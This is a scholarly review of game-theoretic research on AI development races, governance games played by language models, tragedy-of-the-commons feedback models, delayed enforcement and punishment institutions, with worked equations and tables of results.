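The governance models have to assume payoffs, but experimenters running a laboratory game set the payoffs themselves and can concentrate on how people respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a game about a race between two companies, then fitted an evolutionary model to the results.

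### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and played one race. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The immediate payoff per round was 1 unit each if both players chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

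Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Losers always kept their round earnings.

Two players who always play Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%, so both do better if both play Safe once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. But a player who always plays Safe is easy to exploit, because an opponent can win the whole prize by half a step with a single Unsafe move, at a risk of about 8% when the maximum risk is 60%.

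The experiment builds on an evolutionary model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) proposed in *To regulate or not*. Suppose that only the prize matters, and that unsafe developers reach it s times as fast but lose it with probability p. When p > 1 − 1/s, each developer does better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe. Copying favors safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) identifies the range between these thresholds as the one that calls for regulation. At s = 1.5, the range is 33% to 78%. The model therefore predicts Unsafe play at risks of 10% and 60% and Safe play at 90%, although risk in the model doesn't build up with each move as it does in the experiment.

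### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected attitudes to risk to influence people's choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% treatment and 56.4% in the 90% treatment. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had first asked everyone to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a payoff of either 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict Unsafe play in the race.

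Many participants had opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponent, so the researchers revised their model. The new version predicted clearer differences at low risk, and they tested this by adding the 10% treatment. This third group played Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either of the others. (One figure caption reverses the direction of this difference.) The difference is modest, given that the risk was six to nine times smaller. The groups also differed in composition, since 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the others. In regressions that control for nationality, sex and age, the maximum risk had no significant effect on choices after the first round.

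### Exploratory findings

The paper's title refers to an unplanned analysis. The researchers applied logistic regression to the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on, estimating how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The table shows their fullest model.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.83 |
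| Each step ahead, after both played Safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 0.74 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | 1.24 |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | 0.82 |

The opponent's last move has the clearest effect. It would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. But the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline because some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout.

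The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the regression adds 0.466 per step, so the estimated effect of being ahead becomes slightly positive. In a simpler regression with a single effect for race position, that effect is close to zero. Position also depends on earlier choices, since people get ahead by playing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these associations don't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next.

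The regressions also leave most of the variation unexplained. The full model scores 0.04 on a measure of fit for which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent.

### A model with four strategies

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never react to the opponent's moves. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the opponent's last move.

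When the risk is high, a player can do better by staying behind. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so they never win and never face the risk. Their expected payoff is 16.6 units. Two Always Unsafe players get 27.2 each when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 6.8 when it is 90%. At 90%, Conditionally Safe is therefore the only strategy that is an equilibrium against itself. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria are the two strategies that start with Unsafe. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a single early Unsafe move beats it.

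The researchers calculated the expected payoff for every pair of strategies, simulating 10,000 races for each pairing that involved a copier. They then let a population of 100 evolve under the Fermi rule with mutation, and took the long-run share of Unsafe moves as the prediction. At their reference values, a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02, the model predicts 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% Unsafe play at the three risk levels, which is very different from what participants did. With the mutation rate set at 0.05, the best fit came at a selection strength of 0.01, two hundred times weaker than the reference value.

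### How much the payoffs explain

When selection strength is zero, copying is random and the four strategies are equally common on average. Half of all moves are Unsafe, whatever the risk, because each strategy has a mirror image that swaps Safe and Unsafe. Participants' rates of 64%, 56% and 56% are much closer to 50% than to the reference predictions. Weaker selection and more mutation both move every prediction toward 50%, so the fit improves largely because the payoffs matter less.

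A selection strength of 0.01 is still not quite zero, because payoffs in this race differ by tens of units. A person copies someone who earns 10 more with probability 0.52, and someone who earns 50 more with probability 0.62. For a large population, the payoffs above and the best-fit settings imply roughly 87%, 64% and 36% Unsafe play. That is a much steeper decline than participants showed, so unless the researchers rescaled the payoffs, even weaker selection would match the averages better. (They fitted the model to medians, which may differ somewhat.)

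At 90%, Always Unsafe earns about 9 units against an even mix of the four strategies, while Conditionally Safe earns about 39. Selection therefore lowers predicted Unsafe play below one half, but participants played Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the weak selection as behavioral noise. It could also mean that people cared about something the payoffs leave out, such as winning for its own sake.

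The fit is weak evidence for the model because it adjusts two parameters to match three numbers, and the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how the same participants behaved. The 10% treatment comes closest to an independent check, since the revised model had predicted a clearer difference there, but the final calibration used all three groups.

An out-of-sample test would fix both parameters first and then predict play at a new risk level, such as 30%. The model's predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming that people play Unsafe 58% of the time, the overall average, at every risk level. Participants would also need to play many races and see what others earned, because the model describes people copying more successful strategies. In the experiment they played only one race, so they had no opportunity to do this.

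Individual moves would be a stricter test than averages. In an even mix of the four strategies, a player would be about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent's Unsafe move than after a Safe one. The regression suggests a difference of only 15 to 25 points. Real people seem to react to their opponents less consistently than the model's copiers do.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

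Testing people is slow and expensive, and some researchers have used language models as players instead. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses the game between users, developers and regulators from Alalawi and colleagues, with the same payoffs. In each game, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles. The table compares the models' choices in single-round games with the evolutionary predictions.

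| Setting | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust | Usually trust, unsafe AI, lax regulators | Mostly no trust, mixed developers | Like GPT-4o if regulation is cheap, otherwise trust and safe AI |
| Conditional trust, cheap regulation | Trust, safe AI, enforcement | As predicted | No trust, unsafe AI, lax regulators |
| Conditional trust, costly regulation | No trust, unsafe AI, lax regulators | Mostly trust and safe AI | As predicted |

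With conditional trust and low regulation costs, GPT-4o's choices agreed with the evolutionary model, but Mistral Large's contradicted it.

Repetition changed the results too. When the same three players played ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, and its choices moved closer to the evolutionary predictions. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, in the setting with conditional trust, cheap regulation and harmful unsafe AI. Most of these games ended with no trust, unsafe AI and lax regulators, even with GPT-4o, which had cooperated without personalities. But the personalities were close to instructions. For example, the prompt told a risk-averse user to reject new AI systems.

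Balabanova and colleagues had the same two language models play their game with the media as a fourth role. When the media investigated developers, regulators were lax, as the evolutionary model predicts. When the media investigated regulators instead, most regulators were still lax and developers were less safe than predicted.

The published prompt has another problem. It lists the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices, instructs the player to maximize its rewards, and requests only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer. Option A is the cooperative choice for every role, so a model that simply favors the first option would look cooperative. The paper doesn't report a version with the labels swapped.

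Both studies used the same software, which Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) present in *FAIRGAME*. They had already tested it on well-known games and found that outcomes vary with the model, the language of the prompt and the assigned personality. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended the software to handle games with scaled payoffs and more players, and to recognize known strategies in the models' moves.

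### Newer models in the same race

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now old, and no human data exist for the governance games. The AI race has both human data and results from newer models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had nine recent models play the race against copies of themselves. They also refitted the regression on the human data and got practically the same coefficients, which confirms the calculation but adds no new participants.

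| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, reference settings | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Human participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages, but the opponent's last move was much less useful for predicting its choices. That move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices and only 7% in one that predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. For Claude Sonnet 5 the weight was 51%, close to the human figure, though it played Unsafe far less often than people did.

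Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% in the first five rounds suggests that it also mostly played Safe at 60% risk. These choices maximize the two players' joint earnings at each risk level, which makes sense for a model playing against itself, but they are far from what people did.

The models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races played by people into four types of play and assigned each model's races to the nearest type. Of the races played by people, 39% started cautiously, 50% started aggressively, and about 6% fell into each of the other two types. GPT-5-nano started cautiously in 99% of its races. An evolutionary model needs variety in how players act, since copying has no effect in a uniform population.

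Assigned personalities influenced the models' play far more than attitudes to risk influenced people's. Among the human participants, attitude to risk, measured by choice of gamble, had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (r = −0.015). Moving a model from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking personality raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Some models may not follow the game. In a separate test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff.

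### People or agents

Language models may be able to stand in for people because they learned from human writing, which contains a great deal about how people react to companies and regulators. Pham and colleagues cite a study in which simulated participants reproduced the results of three of four classic experiments. That may be good enough for trying out instructions before paying real participants.

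Governance games played by language models have several faults, though, as a test of an evolutionary model of human populations. A thousand runs of one model are a thousand samples of one player, and they vary less than a population would. None of the agents in these games copies a more successful one, so their choices can't show whether copying leads to the outcome the equations predict. Reaching that outcome is weak evidence for the evolutionary model, because a language model given the payoff table and told to maximize its reward can calculate it. A different outcome may come from the wording of the prompt.

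The experiments are more informative about the agents themselves, which increasingly make decisions for people and companies. A population of such agents can also literally evolve if their owners replace the ones that do badly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had already entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies, collecting almost 32,000 decisions.

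*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) treats five current models as the strategies of a single population. Six players with 40 units each contributed to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining money with some probability. For players who care only about expected earnings, reaching the target is worthwhile if that probability is above one half. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share, at every positive risk. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could only lose money. When the models were told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its zero-risk contribution from about 18 units to 0.3, while Grok 4.20 still gave almost 37. By contrast, when people played the original version of this game, half of the groups reached the target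 at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

Huynh and colleagues then applied the Fermi rule to the payoffs that the models had earned in mixed groups. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B won. It contributed least relative to its partners, and whoever gives less than the others in the same group always earns more. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. At risks of 50% and 90%, selection in a population of 30 with random groups favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which always contributed its equal share.

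These winners change when selection is weak. Huynh and colleagues assumed a selection strength of 1, but the real value would depend on how readily owners switch to an agent that earns more. Companies that sell access to several models could estimate it from their customers' switching records.

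## Shared resources and the authorities that police them

The experimenters in these laboratory games fixed the risks before anyone played, but in a fishery, this year's catch changes how much fishing pays next year, which affects how many people overfish. If everyone takes as much as they can, the stock shrinks until they all earn less than they could have by fishing less. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this outcome famous in 1968 as the *tragedy of the commons*, using overgrazed pasture as his example.

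*Feedback-evolving games* model this loop with a replicator equation for the users and a second equation for the resource. The resource is an example of the changing condition r from the first section.

### Collapse and recovery

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) describes the resource by a number n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (replete). Users meet in pairs and either cooperate by taking little or defect by taking a lot. In the main example, a user gets the following payoffs.

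| User and partner | Depleted resource (n = 0) | Replete resource (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperator meets defector | 1 | 0 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 3 | 5 |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating pays better when the resource is depleted, and defecting pays better when it is replete, whatever the partner does. In between, each payoff is a weighted average of the two columns. At n = 0.25, for example, two cooperators get 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 each. If x is the fraction of cooperators, their payoff advantage is (1 + x)(1 − 2n), so

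dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors degrade it, and ε is how fast the resource changes relative to how fast users change strategy. With θ = 2, the resource grows when more than a third of users cooperate.

When the resource is depleted, cooperators earn more than defectors and spread, and the resource recovers. Once it is more than half full, defectors earn more and spread. When fewer than a third of users cooperate, the resource declines again.

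Weitz and colleagues prove that these cycles are neutral, and when the resource changes slowly, their size varies greatly with the starting point. At ε = 0.1, if 50% of users cooperate at the start and the resource is at 40%, the share of cooperators swings between 10% and 69% and the resource between 39% and 61%. If 90% cooperate at the start and the resource is at 1%, the resource swings between about 1% and 99%, and the share of cooperators falls below one in a trillion. A real population would lose its last cooperators long before that, and with none left to copy, the resource would not recover from its next collapse.

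Over any loop, the resource averages one half and the share of cooperators averages 1/(1 + θ). So when cooperators are more effective, fewer of them are needed to maintain the resource, but its average state doesn't improve.

### Leading and following

Oddly, two cooperators in this example earn more from a depleted resource than from a replete one. A general version of the model allows any payoffs in the two states, and the outcome depends on four gains from switching strategy. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) named these gains in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. When the resource is replete, they are the gains from leading a "gold rush" by defecting while others cooperate, and from following one by defecting when others already do. When it is depleted, they are the gains from leading or following an "environmental movement" by cooperating.

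If all four gains are positive, the rest point in the model of Weitz and colleagues is unstable when the product of the two gains from following is larger than the product of the two gains from leading. In one of their examples, the gain from leading the gold rush is 0.5 and the gain from following it is 0.25, while the gain from leading the environmental movement is 0.25 and the gain from following it is 1.5. The products are 0.375 for following and 0.125 for leading, so each movement overshoots and small deviations from the rest point grow.

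The growing swings approach a *heteroclinic cycle* rather than a limit cycle. This cycle connects four states, and in each one everyone uses the same strategy and the resource is either full or empty. On every round, the system stays near each state longer than it did the round before, then moves quickly to the next. Weitz and colleagues call this repeated collapse and recovery the oscillating tragedy of the commons. Lin and Weitz (2019) also found oscillating tragedies in simulations of individuals with random events. When individuals interacted locally, cooperation could spread through space in waves.

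An authority could end the cycle by raising the gain from leading the environmental movement, meaning the gain to a user who cooperates while surrounded by defectors when the resource is depleted. In the example, this gain has to exceed 0.75. At 0.95, the system settles with a third of users cooperating and the resource at 77%. Without this gain, the resource collapses from every mixed starting point.

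In this model, how fast the resource changes affects the path the system takes but not whether the rest point is stable. Speed can affect stability when the resource has dynamics of its own, such as fish that breed or pollution that decays. Tilman and colleagues show that limit cycles can then occur, but only if the environment changes slowly enough compared with behavior. Suppose both gains from leading are 1, both gains from following are 3, and the state of the environment, n, moves toward the current share of cooperators, x, at rate ε, so that dn/dt = ε(x − n). The rest point, with half of users cooperating, is stable if ε is above 0.5. Below that, the system settles into a limit cycle, because users respond to an environment that still reflects their past behavior.

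At the other extreme, *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) assumes that the environment always matches the current share of cooperators. The model then has only one equation, so that share can't cycle and always settles at a rest point.

The shared condition can also be a risk instead of a stock. *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2023) uses a version of the common-fund game that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models, but lets the risk of losing everything rise as contributions fall. In one example, groups of six need three contributors, and contributing costs a member a tenth of their money. If one defector raises the risk as fast as one cooperator lowers it, the system can settle either with half the population contributing and a 32% risk, or with no contributors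 and certain loss, depending on where it starts.

### Inspections, fines and quotas

*Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) adds an authority that sets a quota and checks whether users respect it. The quota is a fixed share of the current stock. The authority catches each violator with probability p and charges a fine F. The stock regrows at rate r when it is small and more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

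With their standard values, law-abiding users together take half of the stock per unit of time, and a population of violators would take 50% more. Let s be the stock as a fraction of its maximum and x the fraction of users who comply. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(pF − 0.25s)

ds/dt = s[r(1 − s) − 0.5(1 + 0.5(1 − x))]

Compliance rises when the expected fine pF exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. That gain is proportional to the stock, so poaching is most profitable when fish are plentiful. The table gives the long-run outcomes for a fine of 0.5.

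| Growth rate of the resource | Chance of detection | Users who comply | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 84% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0% | 25% |

In the first row, everyone obeys the rules and the resource still disappears because the quota is too large. Chen and Szolnoki conclude that users must take the growth rate into account as well as the current stock. In their equations, an authority could prevent this by cutting the quota. If law-abiding users took 15% of the stock per unit of time instead of 50%, a resource with a growth rate of 0.3 would settle at half its maximum.

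When only some users comply, the stock settles at s = pF/0.25, where violating and complying have equal payoffs. This level doesn't depend on the growth rate. If the growth rate in the third row rose from 0.6 to 0.65, the stock would stay at 10% and the share of violators would rise from 16% to 34%. The additional violators would take all of the extra growth. Doubling the chance of detection would double the stock, up to the level at which everyone complies.

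These systems settle instead of cycling because a growing stock slows its own growth, which dampens any swing. The authority also inspects at the same rate whether violations are rare or common, and inspections cost it nothing. The cycles in the toy inspection game and among AI regulators depend on enforcement that reacts to violations.

### Rewards for restraint

Fines can fail if they apply only in certain situations. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study pairs of users who meet many times. A strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for when the partner has just cooperated and one for when the partner has just defected. New strategies appear rarely, differ only slightly from the current one and replace it if they earn more. Cooperating costs the user c and gives the partner a benefit b. An institution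 rewards users who cooperate with a defector and fines those who defect against a cooperator.

The reward in the depleted state must be larger than c to prevent a complete collapse from every starting point. Weitz and colleagues found the same condition, that someone must gain by being the first to hold back. A fine on only those who exploit cooperators can't replace this reward, because there is no one to fine when everyone defects. Chen and Szolnoki's authority fines every violator it catches, so it can restore compliance even when violations are nearly universal.

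In Mandal and colleagues' example, the cost of cooperating (c) is 1 and the benefit (b) is 2 when the resource is depleted. A reward above 3 is enough to rule out collapse, and a fine of 1.6 lowers that threshold to 1.4. Rewards can therefore work without a fine in this model, but only if they are larger than the whole benefit of a cooperative act. Mandal and colleagues conclude that rewards alone may be insufficient. The model leaves out the cost of the incentives, which matters even more for punishment funds that people choose to join.

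Incentives that prevent collapse can still leave the system unstable. With the fine at 1.6, the system settles when the reward is above 1.6 and can enter a limit cycle when the reward is lower. At a reward of 1.5, Mandal and colleagues started the system from two points, with the resource at 28% and at 85%, and both paths approached the same cycle. If the reward and fine in the depleted state add up to less than about 1.2, the resource either recovers fully or collapses, depending on the users' initial strategies.

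### Enforcement that acts on old information

Real authorities learn about violations late. They collect reports, analyze them and agree on a response. Let u be the amount by which violations exceed their usual level, and suppose that the authority corrects deviations at rate k but acts on information that is T months old. Then

du/dt = −k u(t − T).

Without a delay, any deviation shrinks smoothly. With a delay, the authority keeps cracking down after violations have returned to normal, so they fall too low. It then relaxes for too long, and they rise too high.

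To find the longest delay that the system tolerates, look for a wave u = cos(ωt) that neither grows nor shrinks. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), which has to equal −k cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides match when ω = k and ωT = π/2, so the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late. The system is stable if

kT < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

An authority that corrects deviations at a rate of 0.5 a month can therefore tolerate a delay of up to 3.1 months. If its information is less than about three weeks old, violations return to normal without overshooting. With a two-month delay they overshoot, but each swing is 22% as large as the one 9.4 months earlier. With a four-month delay, the swings nearly double in size every 15 months.

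Delay is different from relative adaptation speed, which determined the outcome for lenders who retrain often. An authority can react strongly even when its information is old, or gently when its information is new. If it can't get fresher data, it can restore stability by reacting more gently. At a rate of 0.25 a month, the system can stay stable with a delay of more than six months, but the authority takes longer to correct a real problem.

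The swings can't keep growing, since the share of violators stays between 0 and 100%. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, put the delay into the replicator equation. Let x now be the share of people who break the rules, a their gain from doing so, C the cost of punishment and Δ the delay:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))].

The probability of punishment p rises along an S-shaped curve as violations increase. At the rest point, the expected punishment equals the gain. Near this point, the equation reduces to the linear one above, with a correction rate that depends on the incentives and on how steeply p rises. Itkin proves that for every S-shaped curve of this type with a mixed rest point, the system enters a stable limit cycle when the delay exceeds the limit.

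Itkin's example uses a gain of 2 and a punishment of 7. At the rest point, 63% of people break the rules, and the system tolerates an information delay of 0.47 units of time. Doubling the punishment lowers the share of violators to 54%, but it also lowers the tolerable delay to 0.37, so the authority needs more recent information. If the punishment stays at 7 and the authority reacts half as sharply to a change in violations, the tolerable delay rises to 0.88.

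Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each setting. Some agents chose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, some reacted immediately to the latest alarm level, and some learned from past rewards and punishments. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents chose the most extreme behavior at some point in its second half.

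The agents that reacted immediately were stable in every run without a delay, but 96% of their runs became runaways at delays of eight steps or more. The learning agents were less sensitive to delay, with runaways in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, but they weren't very stable to begin with. In a separate set of runs with a sharper response, only 46% were stable without any delay. The agents with fixed probabilities had no runaways, but this isn't an example for an authority to follow, because punishment can't deter people who never respond to it.

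Other delays in the loop can have the same effect. *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses fixed inspections and fines like those of Chen and Szolnoki, but cooperators put part of their harvest back into the resource, which benefits only after a delay. In one example, the critical delay is 58.3 time units, so the system settles at a delay of 50 and enters a limit cycle at 59. If the expected fine is high enough that everyone complies, no delay destabilizes the system, because users no longer switch back and forth as the resource changes.

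In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025), payoffs depend directly on past cooperation, without a separate resource, and a long enough delay again produces lasting oscillations. *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) reports that cooperation suffers when defectors pay their fines some time after the offense.

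### What a real fishery could test

Chen and Szolnoki drew the idea of central inspection from field research on forest management, but they chose illustrative parameters and checked their equations against simulations of individuals. Itkin also used simulated agents. Mandal and colleagues give fisheries, forests and irrigation systems as examples. They propose experiments and field studies that vary the resource's regrowth rate and initial size, users' chance of later access and the severity of sanctions.

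The inspection model predicts that in a fishery where only some fishers comply, faster breeding of fish will increase violations and leave the stock unchanged, while more inspections will increase the stock. A test would need independent surveys of the stock, since catches reported by violators are unreliable. It would also need random inspections, because inspectors who go where they expect violations would overestimate how common they are.

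Cycles are harder to test, because a fish stock may also rise and fall with the weather or its predators. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the share of cooperators peaks when the resource is recovering and halfway to full. If cooperation instead peaked with the stock, some other process would have to be causing the cycle.

Applying the limit on delay requires only two numbers, the age of an authority's information when it acts and the correction rate. The authority can find the age of its information in its case files. The correction rate is harder to measure, but the authority could estimate it by changing the inspection rate in randomly chosen ports and recording how quickly violations respond.

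## Punishment institutions that people can join or leave

The authorities in the previous section exist whether or not users support them. Many small communities instead pay for their own enforcement, for example by hiring someone to guard an irrigation canal. The guard stays only as long as enough people pay. In a model of such a community, supporting the institution is a strategy.

### The cost of punishing free riders

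Experimental economists study such communities with the *public goods game*. In one version, five people each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common project. The experimenter triples every contribution and divides it equally among the other four. If everyone contributes, each person gives 1 and receives 3, a gain of 2. If one person contributes nothing, that person gains 3 and the others gain 1.25 each. People get nothing back from their own contributions, so if they copy whoever is most successful, the group ends up with nobody contributing and nobody gaining.

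Fines can make it worthwhile to contribute to a shared project. Under *peer punishment*, individuals fine free riders after the game and pay something for each fine. Under *pool punishment*, people pay before the game into a fund that fines free riders, so they pay even when nobody free rides. Under either system, some people may contribute to the project but leave the punishing to others. If the strategy of these *second-order free riders* takes over, nobody is left to fine free riders.

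Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compared the two systems. In their main example, a peer punisher pays 0.7 for each free rider in the group, and a free rider loses 0.7 for each peer punisher. A fund payer pays 0.7 in advance, and a free rider loses 0.7 for each fund payer. People can also stay out of the game and earn 1. The table shows what one person earns when the other four group members all support the same system.

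| One person's strategy | Others are peer punishers | Others pay into a fund that fines free riders | Others pay into a fund that also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes and supports punishment | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes only | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Free rides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the fund fines only free riders, non-payers earn 0.7 more than payers, so the payers die out. The fund can last only if it also fines non-payers, which it can do because everyone knows in advance who has paid. Peer punishers have no such record. When everyone contributes, nobody punishes, so second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, act and earn the same as punishers. The share of punishers then drifts at random, and once it falls below 37 in a population of 100, free riders earn more than contributors.

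### The option to stay out

If everyone has to play, the population in the model ends up all free riders under either system. A lone fund payer among free riders loses 1.7 and can fine only the few people in the same group. With the payoffs above, paying into a fund earns more than free riding only when at least 62 people in 100 already pay.

The option to stay out removes this obstacle. When nobody contributes, free riders earn nothing and people who stay out earn 1, so people leave the game. Once nearly everyone has left, a lone contributor finds no partner and also earns 1. If a second contributor appears by chance, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet, or 1.3 each if both pay into a fund, and others copy them, which restarts cooperation. If the contributors don't support punishment, free riders soon exploit them and the cycle begins again.

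Sigmund and colleagues calculated the share of time each strategy dominates in the long run, assuming that people always copy whoever earns more and that mutations are rare. Their formulas give these shares for a population of 100.

| Systems available | Contributes only | Free rides | Stays out | Pays into fund | Peer punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that fines free riders | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – |
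| Fund that also fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% |
| Both, non-payers not fined | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Both, non-payers fined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fund prevails in the last row because it lasts longer than peer punishment, not because fund payers drive out peer punishers. A single fund payer among peer punishers earns 1.3 while the others earn 2, and soon stops paying into the fund. Peer punishment breaks down through drift after about 400 mutations on average. Free riders then take over, people leave the game, and the next system to establish itself is equally likely to be a fund, peer punishment or contributing without punishment. Once a fund is in place, no single person gains by switching to another strategy.

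This stability lowers everyone's payoff by 0.7 a round, or 35% of what a population of peer punishers earns. The fund also sustains cooperation at much higher rates of experimentation than peer punishment does. With peer punishment, cooperation collapses and most people stay out if one decision in a hundred is random.

### A critical mass

An institution can fail to form even if it would last once it existed, which Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025) call the "institution bootstrapping problem". Their paper, *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, adapts a model by Powers and colleagues in which people can defect, contribute, or contribute and also monitor others. Defectors benefit from the common pool as much as everyone else, but monitors may catch and punish them.

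The model has four important quantities: the contribution α, the fraction β of the pool that goes to monitors as pay, the loss s to a defector who is punished, and the cost δ to a monitor of punishing. Each monitor makes p checks. If nobody defects, monitoring pays exactly as well as contributing alone when monitors make up αβ/(pδ) of the population. A defector then expects to lose ps times that fraction, or αβs/δ. This is more than the contribution if

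βs > δ.

The institution can last if monitors are paid enough, or punishment is severe enough, relative to the cost of punishing. Powers and colleagues derived conditions of this kind. In the example of Anagnou and colleagues, where β = 0.2 and s = 1, the institution can last at δ = 0.1, with monitors making up 40% of the population, but not at δ = 0.5.

Even at the lower cost, universal defection is also stable. With α = 1 and p = 5, the first monitor among 20 people loses 1.3, while each defector loses 0.25 on average. If everyone who joined also monitored, joining would be worthwhile only once more than 26% of people had joined, or at least six of the 20.

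Powers and colleagues suggested that outside cooperators or misjudged costs could help a group pass this threshold. Anagnou and colleagues explored misjudgment. If people overestimate the expected punishment by half, the threshold in the example falls from 26% to about 17%. If they underestimate it by a quarter, the threshold rises to about 35%. Some psychological experiments find that people overweight small probabilities, so that a 10% risk might feel like 14%, but others find the opposite. None of these experiments involved social rules.

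Random errors in perceived risk also lower the critical mass, even when they cancel out across the group. Anagnou and colleagues attribute this to a lower limit on the errors. When few people monitor, the true risk is close to zero, so people can greatly overestimate it but can't underestimate it by much. The critical mass gets smaller as perceptions vary more.

This argument assumes that people act on the punishment they expect. Someone who copies successful neighbors would see that defectors usually go unpunished, and so would defect. Anagnou and colleagues themselves chose how large the biases and errors were, so a real group might benefit less from its mistakes than the simulated groups did.

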